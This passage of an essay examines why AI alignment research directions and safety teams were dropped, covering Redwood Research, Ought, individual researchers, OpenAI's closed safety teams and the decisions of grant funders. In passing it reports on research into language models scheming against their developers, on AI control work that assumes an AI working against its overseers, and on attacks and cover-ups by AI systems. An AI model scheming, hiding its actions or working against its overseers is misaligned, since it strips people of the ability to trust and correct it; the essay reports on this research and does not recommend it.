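Those scores are less impressive than they sound. The network's error was 4.30 with shuffled answers and 1.22 under the fullest explanation, which gives a score of 1 − 1.22 ÷ 4.30, or 72%. But 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored the brackets and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have an error of about 0.57 and score 87%. The researchers later said they should have published this comparison. They still thought the explanation captured something real, because the network makes very confident predictions and confident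 mistakes add heavily to the error.

They also studied induction, a language model's tendency to continue a pattern from earlier in the text, such as predicting "Potter" after "Harry" if the two have already appeared together. The simple explanation of how a small model did this scored 35%. An expanded version, which allowed information to travel by several more routes, scored 86%.

Greenblatt tried to work out how very small language models choose between "is" and "was". He read a huge number of examples and found a long list of overlapping rules of thumb, with corrections to the rules and corrections to the corrections. He couldn't find a simple way to write them all down, and most of this work was never published.

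In their causal scrubbing post, Redwood researchers still expected the method to be a big part of the group's future interpretability work. But in December 2022, during a week's break in an interpretability training course he was running, Shlegeris wondered whether the field deserved so much of Redwood's effort, and he became much more sceptical. When he and Greenblatt listed problems that interpretability might solve, they kept finding an easier way to start on each one.

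Charbel-Raphaël, a critic of interpretability from outside Redwood, suspected in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that Redwood had stopped its interpretability work because other methods usually do the job better. Shlegeris gives more weight to the test scores. In a later comment on the causal scrubbing post, he wrote that the post's negative results led Redwood to abandon interpretability a few months afterwards, and that he wished Redwood had never started it.

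Greenblatt recalls that the two of them were already much more pessimistic before the course began, yet it brought in between 30 and 50 junior people to work on interpretability. Some will have learned useful skills, but the two researchers were training newcomers in a direction they were about to leave.

It is less clear whether Redwood should have avoided the field altogether. Its critics were impressed by one of its papers, which traced how a language model works out which person a sentence refers to. Greenblatt blames many of the mistakes on the team's inexperience in research, including in knowing when to give up. He also wonders whether Redwood has overcorrected and now takes on too little ambitious work. The group moved on to studying how to use AI systems safely even if those systems are working against the people in charge.

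### Ought and factored cognition

Ought, a nonprofit founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, began by asking whether a group of people could solve a hard problem by splitting it into small ones, if each person saw only their own piece. Ought called this factored cognition. To judge whether a medical trial is trustworthy, for example, one person might check how the doctors assigned patients to treatments, another how many patients dropped out, and a third whether the conclusion follows from the first two answers.

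The idea came largely from Paul Christiano's work on alignment. If people can check any piece of reasoning in small steps, they might be able to supervise an AI system too capable for any one of them to follow as a whole.

Ought tested this with human participants. In one experiment, reported in January 2020, people judged short arguments about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument. The method caught some false arguments because at least one step looked implausible. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, so the method was unreliable even for arguments with only a few steps.

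The work showed how much effort it would take to find out whether factored cognition can work, because a person had to answer every small question. It didn't settle the matter, since better instructions or different kinds of argument might have reduced the disagreement.

Language models soon offered a cheaper way to answer these questions. Ought turned to building Elicit, an assistant that uses language models to help with research tasks such as finding and summarising papers. Elicit became a separate company in 2023.

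Ought's move to Elicit was more a pivot than a rejection of its original idea, since Elicit also breaks research questions into smaller steps that people can inspect. But the test of success changed. Ought's experiments could have shown that splitting up questions doesn't work, while a research assistant can attract plenty of users without showing whether the same approach would keep a much more capable system honest.

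### Individuals who left

In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, Richard Möhn (2020) describes several attempts over four years to become an alignment researcher. In 2018 he applied for a job at Ought, which didn't hire him, but he improved one of its programs anyway. Over the four years he experimented with interrupting AI systems as they learned, wrote planning software in the hope that another organisation would hire him, built programs that split up questions, and finally studied what happens when a system's overseer makes mistakes. By that last project, he was learning the basics of machine learning for the third time.

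Christiano paid for nine months of Möhn's work. When that funding ended, two funds turned Möhn down. He lived in southern Japan, far from other alignment researchers, and didn't want to move for family reasons. He later wrote that he should have done all his projects in one area, because jumping around had meant "starting from scratch" every time.

If a large move sets a researcher back three years, as in the earlier pessimistic estimate, someone who makes one every year never recovers. Möhn often chose projects to impress a particular employer, so his changes had little to do with evidence against the directions he was leaving.

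Losing funding doesn't always make a researcher abandon a direction. Abram Demski continued the same research after he lost his place at MIRI, but he had a reputation and believed in what he was doing. Möhn wrote that he always doubted whether his research was useful, whereas he could tell whether software worked.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso left for nearly the opposite reason. He had worked at Redwood, where he helped develop causal scrubbing, and then at the research group FAR.AI. He quit in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. He thought current methods would be enough. Language models learn a lot about human values from the text they train on, and AI has improved smoothly, so he expected developers to be able to correct their mistakes.

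Other researchers quoted in the same article accept some of this but think the hardest part is still to come. Jan Leike of Anthropic says that researchers have been doing alignment "on easy mode", because models aren't yet much more capable than people. Greenblatt expects many methods to stop working once models are. Later events, including the attacks and cover-ups by AI systems that contributed to Anthropic's change of priorities, have made Garriga-Alonso's position harder to defend.

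If he was wrong, this was an unusual case of leaving too early. His decision depended on how much of the whole problem he thought remained, so he could have made this mistake even if he was right about every weakness in his own research.

In late 2023, Redwood had just published the first paper in its new direction and was promoting the agenda widely when Greenblatt started a different project, on whether language models would scheme against their developers. He did so because it looked promising and possibly easy, not because the existing agenda had disappointed him. After about six weeks of focused work, he had most of the new project's main results. His colleagues carried on with the existing agenda, so Redwood would have lost little if the new project had failed. Shlegeris thinks it was a great decision, although it went against the usual advice that a small organisation should concentrate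 on one thing.

### How quickly they left, and who decided

Redwood worked on interpretability for roughly a year before its leaders seriously doubted the direction, then abandoned it within a few months. MIRI continued its undisclosed research for at least a year after first publishing doubts about it.

Redwood had 6 to 15 researchers in its first two years. Its small size probably helped it change course, but that can't be the main reason, because MIRI's team was only slightly larger. Redwood also had a test that scored explanations numerically, and MIRI had nothing comparable. Redwood's leaders did much of the research themselves, so the people who saw the bad results could act on them.

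Attitude may have mattered too. Shlegeris thinks that he and Greenblatt had "more negativity in our hearts" than other interpretability researchers. When a method failed to do what they wanted, they counted that as a failure and didn't look for another use for it. They were similarly unsentimental about Redwood itself. After the first paper in their new direction, they seriously considered closing the organisation and going to work at AI companies. When employees asked about job security, the honest answer was that they had none.

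Abandoning research agendas quickly is hard on staff. The 2023 critics praised Redwood for being willing to drop weak agendas, unlike academic laboratories that stick to one for years. But they also reported several rounds of layoffs and about ten departures, and argued that Redwood could have avoided some of this by testing its ideas before hiring so many people.

Redwood's adversarial-training project shows that a small group can also be slow to change course. Redwood thought the work was going well at the end of 2021, published a frank assessment of it the following September, and then spent several more months on simpler versions. It could have stopped at any time, but it hadn't begun with a short project that would have shown it sooner what it was bad at. Shlegeris now wishes it had started with one that took a month.

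Individuals have, in principle, even more freedom to change course. Möhn needed nobody's permission to leave, but he took four years to do it, and funders partly made the decision for him by turning him down. Because he worked alone, he had few colleagues who might have warned him early that changing subjects was hurting him.

### What these accounts leave out

Möhn's post about leaving became his most popular on the forum where he published it, but few people who leave write about it. Most who fail to get a second grant probably just find another job. Those who do write may have more friends in the field or more hope of returning to it, and Möhn was helping to run an alignment training programme within a year. We therefore can't tell from these accounts how often researchers leave or which reason is most common.

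Later events also affect how people explain their decisions. Möhn dated his additions, so readers can see how his view of his four years in alignment changed. In March 2020 he thought his biggest strategic mistake had been to seek results and jobs before he had studied enough machine learning. By December he thought that doing projects straight away might have been fine if he had stuck to one area, and that perhaps the area should have been programming languages.

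Shlegeris and Greenblatt's new direction has gone well, which makes it easy for them to think they should have spent their time on something other than interpretability. If the new direction had failed, they might have viewed their interpretability work more favorably. They don't know what another year of that work would have produced.

Accounts written at the time can mislead as well. Redwood's first announcement of the classifier results was too positive, and Shlegeris says the group felt pressure to look strong because it was competing with Anthropic for staff. Redwood's answers from October 2021 are more useful for checking the later story because it gave them before it had results to defend. Its biggest worry then was that its projects would succeed but turn out to be useless. Instead, its first project missed its target, and someone else later found a less ambitious version of the same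 idea useful.

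## Safety teams closed by OpenAI

OpenAI executives closed three safety teams between May 2024 and early 2026. The *Financial Times* reported that they closed a fourth in July 2026, which the company denies. OpenAI didn't attribute any of these changes to disappointing research, whereas Redwood's leaders acted on their own results.

| Team | Started | Ended | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
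| AGI Readiness | Unclear | October 2024 | Unclear |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Early 2026 | About 16 months |
| Preparedness | 2023 | July 2026, according to a report that OpenAI disputes | About three years, if it ended |

### The Superalignment team's bet

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

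Existing alignment methods relied on people judging what a model did, so they would stop working once models did things people couldn't evaluate. The team therefore wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at this research as a person, which might also make other research directions easier to test. OpenAI could then use vast amounts of computing power to have such systems align more capable ones. To check the first automated researcher, the team planned to search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal activity. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods detected them.

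One part of the plan was weak-to-strong generalisation. People supervising a superhuman system would be much like a weak model supervising a strong one, so the team could study the problem with existing models. It trained a strong model on a weaker model's answers, including the mistakes, and checked whether the strong model learned the intended task or copied the mistakes. For example, the weak model might get 60% of answers right, and the strong model might get 90% when trained on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75% when trained on the weak model's answers, it has recovered half the gap.

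In December 2023 the team reported that strong models often did better than the weaker models that supervised them, though usually not as well as if they had been trained on correct answers. This was a promising start but a long way from an automated researcher. The result doesn't explain why OpenAI closed the team five months later.

### Why the team lasted ten months

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI then told the remaining 25 or so members of their team that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. But *OpenAI disbands team devoted to artificial intelligence risks* (Trends MENA) reports that the company had begun dissolving the team weeks earlier. If so, the closure may have contributed to the resignations rather than resulted from them.

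Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that products had taken precedence over safety. About six anonymous sources told Kahn that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Most of those who discussed the timing said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever joined a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. One said it had existed from the beginning. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

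The promise was vague enough that people could disagree about whether OpenAI had broken it. One source said the company never told the team whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or most of the total in the fourth year. The difference matters because AI companies' computing power grows quickly. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units when it made the promise, and its supply doubled every year after the first. Five units a year, or 20 over four years, would be 5% of its supply in the first year but only about 0.6% in the fourth. If OpenAI had meant to provide most of the total at the end, it hadn't yet broken its promise in May 2024, when it closed the team that was supposed to use the computing power.

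Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded that the company needed rigorous testing and a close connection between safety work and model development. Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models in development and less theory about how to make future models safe. Google DeepMind's interpretability team later came to a similar view of research strategy after disappointing tests of its own method, but Altman and Brockman didn't cite any result from Superalignment. Superalignment's plan was also largely experimental, so a preference for experiments over theory is a weak reason to close the team.

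### The later closures

The AGI Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage, worked on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person. When Brundage left in October 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its staff to other teams. The part that studied economics moved under the company's new chief economist, Fortune (2024) reported. Fortune also described problems over the research Brundage wanted to publish, but these were unrelated to the quality of the research.

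A month earlier, OpenAI had created the Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's job as promoting the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. In early 2026 OpenAI moved its seven members to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist", a post he left that July. Ropek's (2026) *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI considered this a routine reorganisation and said the staff were doing similar work elsewhere. Because the team's purpose was so broad, it is hard to identify a research direction that could have ended with it.

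Aleksander Mądry set up the Preparedness team in 2023 to check models for catastrophic risks before release. OpenAI reassigned him the following year, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. A later head, Dylan Scandinaro, arrived from Anthropic in February 2026 and held the post for about five months.

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and divided its work among other teams. OpenAI denied this and said it still had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologises for repeating the original report and says the only change to the team was that Scandinaro changed jobs. But The Next Web's *OpenAI split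 up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) says that nobody disputes the new division of responsibilities, and that the *Financial Times* hasn't withdrawn its report.

Both sides therefore agree that Preparedness lost its leader and that different people lead work on different risks, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team.

OpenAI says it has been moving safety work closer to model development. In July 2026 it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the company was training models faster and releasing them sooner, which made safety harder to coordinate. He told Wired reporter Zeff that safety staff should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic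 AI risks* reports that Brockman gave a similar explanation for the changes to Preparedness.

The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman had told employees to cut back on "side quests". OpenAI could have wanted both better coordination and a simpler organisation, and neither motive is evidence against the research.

### Where Superalignment's research went

John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, took over Leike's responsibilities in May 2024, according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*. Two years later Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* reports his testimony that other teams were doing some of the research once done by Superalignment and AGI Readiness. He also described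 an alignment team that helps train models to follow human values. That work could include weak-to-strong generalisation, but it could also mean the much narrower aim of making the next product behave well.

Superalignment's research direction is easier to follow outside OpenAI. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and announced that his new team would work on weak-to-strong generalisation, automated alignment research and supervising tasks that people struggle to evaluate, all of which had been central to Superalignment. Anthropic later used AI agents to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, which also combined two parts of the original Superalignment plan.

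For Leike, then, this was a change of employer and not a pivot.

However, few organisations could have continued the work. When OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, the British government's fund for independent research, it pointed out that independent researchers often can't explore questions that require the most advanced models and a lot of computing power. Superalignment's main approach required both. A mathematician who loses a job can continue with a small grant, as Abram Demski tried to do after leaving MIRI, but a team that needs thousands of chips has to find another large AI company.

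Even when a company keeps most of a closed team's staff, some of their work may end. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AGI Readiness, testified that OpenAI let team members look for other jobs in the company, but she left because she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, Piedmont Exedra reported.

### What the closures cost

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety at the company and only about 16 remained by that August. He described people giving up individually, so the team closures can't account for the whole decline and may have been partly a result of it. Kolter's figure of about 200 people working on safety in 2026 includes people who work on guardrails and investigations for current products, so it doesn't show that OpenAI had replaced the AGI safety staff who left.

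The field lost less than OpenAI did, since Leike and others continued similar work elsewhere. When OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, about 37 months remained of the original four years, or nearly 80 person-years for the 25 remaining members. If they all found useful work and each lost three months to the move, the direct loss was about six person-years. This estimate excludes the value of working as a group with a shared plan, which could be the larger loss.

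It also leaves out projects that never started. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, but outsiders don't know what most of those ideas were or how far they got.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published an assessment of whether the Superalignment plan was working. In 2023 it wrote that if it didn't become highly confident in its solutions, it hoped its findings would help others "plan appropriately". To do that, other researchers would have needed to know which parts of the plan looked promising, which had failed and which the team hadn't properly tried. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" gave this information for only one part.

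Former employees had a strong financial reason not to provide the missing account. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never done this and would change the agreements. But thezvi's *OpenAI*, a blog post on the departures, reports that William Saunders, who had worked on Superalignment, answered "no comment" when asked why he had resigned. Kokotajlo refused to sign and gave up shares worth 85% of his family's wealth.

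MIRI kept its research secret but at least announced that the research had largely failed. Superalignment's most visible result is its closure, which people can easily mistake for a verdict on the research. The closure is very weak evidence about whether automated alignment research is worth pursuing.

### When merging teams can help

The argument for merging teams is strongest for work like Preparedness. Its staff tested models OpenAI was about to release, so they needed to know what the engineers were building and have time to influence it. The Next Web points out that a separate risk team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on. Putting biology and cybersecurity specialists beside the people who build the models could prevent that.

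Some evidence suggests that the work survived the reorganisation. OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model in August 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, which links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. No earlier model had received that rating. The company was therefore still applying the framework after the reported closure, though this doesn't show whether the old arrangement would have done better.

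Merging could have helped Superalignment get computing power. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to get it. A research chief who was also responsible for safety might have found this easier.

But the same person would have had to weigh the team's needs against those of the next model. Superalignment was preparing for systems that didn't exist yet, so its work had no launch to influence and could always be postponed. Long-term research therefore needs protection that pre-release testing may not. A company that merges the two needs to reserve people and computing power for the research. OpenAI's public promise of computing power was not enough to protect Superalignment's work.

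The Next Web argues that, with responsibility for risks divided up, no single team now sees all of them, and outsiders will find it harder to tell who should have raised an alarm. OpenAI responds that everyone reports to Jain. Whether that works depends on whether she can delay a release, which the reporting structure doesn't show.

### The four-year deadline

Superalignment's deadline was a target, though it resembled a kill criterion in having a date, July 2027, and a fairly demanding condition. OpenAI said that solving the problem included convincing machine-learning and safety researchers that it was solved. But OpenAI didn't say that it would stop if the team failed, or what the team should have achieved after one or two years.

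OpenAI closed the team with almost four fifths of the time remaining, when there was little evidence for or against its plan. If the plan had a 20% chance of being sound, and a sound plan had a 4% chance each month of producing a decisive result, ten months without one would lower the chance that the plan was sound only to 14%. If the shortage of computing power had cut the monthly chance to 1%, the chance that the plan was sound would fall only to 18%.

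When the leaders resigned, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave OpenAI a 3% chance of announcing a solution by the end of June 2027, down from about 5% a week earlier. A 5% chance of solving such an important problem could easily justify the work, but missing the deadline would have surprised almost nobody, so an intermediate test would have been more informative. For example, OpenAI could have tested whether an automated researcher could find hidden flaws in deliberately misaligned models by mid-2025, and do it better than simpler methods.

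Such a test would also have required the company to give the team an agreed amount of computing power by a certain date. If the company hadn't done so, nobody could fairly have counted a missed milestone against the research. The researchers needed protection from managers who could withhold resources or end the project before the test.

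## What funders reward and whether they set stopping rules

OpenAI's managers closed safety teams without finding that the teams' research had failed. Funders can do much the same to researchers outside AI companies by not renewing a grant, so it matters what funders reward and whether they decide in advance when to stop funding a project.

### How concentrated the money is

Manifund estimates what the main funders give to AI safety, which includes policy work and training as well as alignment research.

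| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250 million |

With a few smaller funders included, the 2025 total was about $550 million, and Coefficient provided nearly three quarters of it. Its share should fall to roughly 60% in 2026. These figures are rough because some money is counted twice when funders give to one another, and because Manifund has published two forecasts for Longview, $200 million and $350 million. Coefficient's own total for 2025, $351 million, covers a different set of grants.

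SFF is much smaller and less steady. It reports giving about $42 million in 2023, $24 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. Jaan Tallinn provided all the money in the 2025 round, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* finds that 86% of it went to AI. A group that relied on SFF could have lost support in 2024 even if its research was going as well as before.

Manifund lists only about $3 million for the Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects. The Frontier Model Forum says the AI Safety Fund, which companies and philanthropists finance, gave 11 grantees just over $5 million in one round. The British government supports the Alignment Project and has put £59 million into the Safeguarded AI programme.

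A group with several funders can still depend on the largest one. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the main supporters of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. But SFF's 2025 recommendation for FAR.AI was only $0.9 million, and most of that depended on FAR.AI raising money elsewhere.

When one funder dominates, a direction it rejects could disappear from the whole field. SFF's method gives some protection because it tends to fund projects that at least one adviser is excited about, even if the others aren't. MIRI let its Agent Foundations team go in 2024. The next year, SFF (2025) recommended $593,000 for a programme run by Sam Eisenstat, who had worked at MIRI, $244,000 for a network of agent foundations researchers, and $140,000 for the laboratory that continues Vanessa Kosoy's work. These recommendations total almost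 $1 million, or about 3% of the round, which is enough to sustain a small theory programme but not to expand it much.

### Four grants to MIRI

In 2016, Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, published an unusually frank assessment of MIRI. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed MIRI's recent papers on agent foundations, and one staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Coefficient concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the agenda had less potential than other research it might support. It compared the work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

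Open Philanthropy therefore decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It still gave $500,000 because it was unsure of its judgement and valued MIRI's early work in drawing attention to alignment.

Open Philanthropy also set something close to a stopping rule. It planned to reassess MIRI after two years and said it would probably renew the grant only if it saw a stronger case for agent foundations, impressive results from the machine-learning agenda, or some other new benefit. But the last condition was so broad that most active organisations could meet it.

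The reassessment didn't happen as planned, because Open Philanthropy renewed the grant early.

| Date | Grant | Open Philanthropy's position |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | Strong reservations about the research |
| Late 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | Still sceptical, but one reviewer was very positive |
| 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | Much the same arguments for and against, with a committee setting the amount |
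| April 2020 | $7.7 million over two years | MIRI's largest grant up to then |

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes the early renewal largely to a favorable review of logical induction by an outstanding machine-learning researcher. One review may have deserved that much weight, because MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If that was right, a favorable review was much stronger evidence than an unfavorable one. But Open Philanthropy had already consulted a dozen people, and even weak research will impress someone if enough people read it.

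The review also covered only part of the work the grant funded. MIRI could spend the money on anything, and its undisclosed research soon became its largest programme. A grant made partly because of praise for logical induction therefore helped pay for work the reviewer hadn't assessed.

When Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI in 2019, it wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before. It made its largest grant to MIRI in April 2020, four months after Nate Soares said he was disappointed with the undisclosed research and eight months before he wrote that the research had largely failed. That grant and the rest of the 2019 grant covered about 60% of MIRI's predicted spending for two years, according to MIRI (2020). MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that Open Philanthropy usually preferred to provide no more than half of an organisation's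 money, partly to protect the organisation's independence.

So the grants grew as MIRI's doubts did. But they may also have made it easier for MIRI to abandon the research. A grant tied to the undisclosed research would have given MIRI a financial reason to continue it, whereas MIRI kept its general support money when it changed direction. MIRI says it didn't need to raise money while it reconsidered its strategy because it had received large grants in 2020 and 2021 and was spending less on research. It expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for about two years.

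An organization that changes direction may lose funding later. MIRI didn't know how many of the funders that had supported its alignment research would also pay for policy and public communication.

### Short grants and long renewals

Individual researchers have much less freedom than MIRI did. A researcher with a one-year grant might have to apply for the next one after ten months. If the funder renewed only grants that had produced a milestone by then, it would end about a third of the sound directions that progress quickly and nine in ten of those that progress slowly, as in the earlier example with a ten-month deadline.

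A sensible researcher would respond by choosing a project that is certain to produce something within ten months. But Richard Möhn spent four years on unrelated projects because the need to impress somebody soon made him abandon too many of them.

Established groups now get larger and longer grants. Redwood is receiving more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three. Coefficient Giving also gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving encourages strong grantees to ask for more, including for higher salaries and more computing power.

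This gives researchers more time, but it can make a direction harder to leave. A group that doubles its staff for one agenda has twice as many people to retrain or lay off when the agenda fails, a problem that Redwood's critics raised in 2023.

Still, Redwood is good evidence that funders don't always reward continuity. It gave up adversarial training and interpretability, published a frank account of the first failure, and now has far more money than before. Coefficient praises the directions it took up afterwards. A group with trusted leaders can evidently change course without losing its funder, though an unknown researcher may not be trusted in the same way.

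### When funders know the people they fund

Redwood had unusually close ties to Open Philanthropy. The 2023 critics reported that an Open Philanthropy co-chief executive sat on Redwood's board, that Redwood leaders had current or past relationships with one Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and that another grantmaker was married to a board member. Many Open Philanthropy staff worked in an office that Redwood ran. Redwood received its first grant, for $10 million, in 2021, when it had little to show beyond its founders' reputations.

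Such ties are common in a small field. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, reports that its sources generally thought people handled these ties in good faith. But it warns that when funders and researchers live and work together, groupthink can be mistaken for truth. In the 2025 SFF round, MIRI's chief executive and Nate Soares were among the advisers who evaluated applications, and MIRI was recommended for $1.6 million. Only $46,000 of this came from their group of advisers, so there is little sign that they steered money to MIRI.

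Personal ties could delay an exit if a grantmaker doesn't want to end a friend's job. They could also speed one up, because people tell a trusted funder about failures they wouldn't publish. But the critics thought Redwood had less reason to write up its results for anyone else because Open Philanthropy already knew what it was doing. They estimated that writing up a project takes only 10–20% of the total effort, and thought most projects worth doing were worth writing up.

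Redwood left its failed directions fairly quickly, so these ties don't seem to have stopped it from leaving. They more plausibly protected the organisation. This protection can be good for research if it lets people admit failure safely, but it is unfair to groups without such connections and could keep a group funded even if it fails repeatedly.

### Who gets credit for a failure

Funders often look for a few big successes. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that because giving is "hits-based", a few successes can prove the value of its programme, in which experienced people choose grants on its behalf. Its example is $143,000 that helped start the research group Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient.

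This is a reasonable way to judge a whole set of risky grants, since one great success can make up for many failures. But it gives nobody a reason to find out which failures could have stopped sooner. In Manifund's example, a larger grant from another funder also counts as a sign of success. If funders rely on each other's decisions like this, a direction can look successful because it attracts money, regardless of what it has done for alignment.

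ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, says it celebrates a failed project as "a learning or pivot" and reflects this in its funding agreements and reviews. A policy like this helps only if people whose projects fail can get their next grant. The best test would be to compare how often ARIA funds them again with how often it again funds people whose projects succeeded.

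### Deadlines and exit grants

Alignment funders set conditions, but the published ones seldom specify what research result would end a grant. In 2025, for example, SFF pledged to match other donations to MIRI dollar for dollar, up to $1.39 million, if they were made by 31 December. How much SFF paid therefore depended on MIRI's ability to persuade donors rather than on the quality of its work.

Funders can also make a planned exit easier by paying for it. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety a $1.87 million "exit grant" to cover about a year of operations. Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* (2024) records a $423,500 exit grant for AI safety policy work.

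An exit grant gives people time to find another funder or another job, which is especially useful if they need months to retrain. Both organisations could also turn to SFF, which in its 2025 round supported the Center for AI Safety with about $434,000 and recommended $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation. But the public descriptions of the two exit grants don't explain why the support was ending, so another funder couldn't tell from them whether to worry about the work.

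Sometimes a funder leaves so that another can take over. Open Philanthropy closed its programme for university AI safety groups and passed most of them to Kairos, which it thought was well placed to run the funding. It said it generally liked to move small grants elsewhere when it could. The groups could continue, much as METR did after it left the Alignment Research Center.

Coefficient has recently made its decisions much faster. A typical grant needs approval from one person besides the main investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. The institute will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. By contrast, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 after a long review by a dozen experts.

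Faster grant decisions make sense if time is short and money is plentiful. But a funder that investigates less before making a grant should rely more on what it learns afterwards. Coefficient doesn't seem to have published what would make it stop funding its largest new grantees, though the grant agreements may contain private milestones. Publishing at least some of those milestones would help other researchers see failures when they happen.

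### ARIA's cancelled £18 million award

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme came closer to having kill criteria. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple and aimed to show that people could use powerful AI through a "gatekeeper", a system that would let an AI's work through only if it came with a mathematical guarantee of safety. One part would build the mathematical tools, another would train AI to use them, and a third would apply the results to areas such as energy grids.

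For the second part, ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single nonprofit, to spend in 2026 and 2027. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), asked applicants to propose technical milestones and a numerical measure for each objective. They had to compare their expected progress with what off-the-shelf tools could already do, and allow for improvements in AI that would happen anyway. The call encouraged them to list many hypotheses, since they would "want to drop most of them" as they learned more.

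ARIA cancelled the award shortly before applications closed on 1 October 2025, so no team had to meet these milestones. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought companies would soon develop many of the abilities he had planned to fund, and that he would probably reject every applicant.

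Even so, it hadn't occurred to Dalrymple that he could stop the selection. When he mentioned his doubts to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. This fits the idea that people may find it easier to end a project they didn't start, although Dalrymple, who had started this one, needed little persuading.

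The exit wasted fairly little because ARIA hadn't yet made the award. Before the final competition, it had planned to fund up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals, according to the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Five teams of four people working full-time would have spent about six person-years. Some of that work may have been useful elsewhere, and ARIA kept the £18 million and moved it to the mathematical tools.

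ARIA later cancelled the planned second round of applications to physical systems too. *Safeguarded AI* says that ARIA let all the first-round projects run to their scheduled end and considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity.

ARIA may have abandoned part of its original plan too early. It had wanted the nonprofit to be a model of good governance and security, and had barred for-profit companies and universities from running the work directly. A commercial AI system that is good at proofs would supply the technical ability but not that kind of organisation. In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, gives a second reason for the pivot that partly answers this concern. She thinks governments and companies have become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only through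 a gatekeeper.

In January 2026, Dalrymple also cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, Transformer reports. ARIA made its decision before then and doesn't give his revised estimate as a reason.

ARIA changed course because circumstances outside the research had changed, rather than because an experiment failed, as was also true of MIRI's turn to policy. A milestone based only on the research would not have detected this. The most important question in the call turned out to be what AI would soon do anyway, and a funder could ask it again every few months.

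### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

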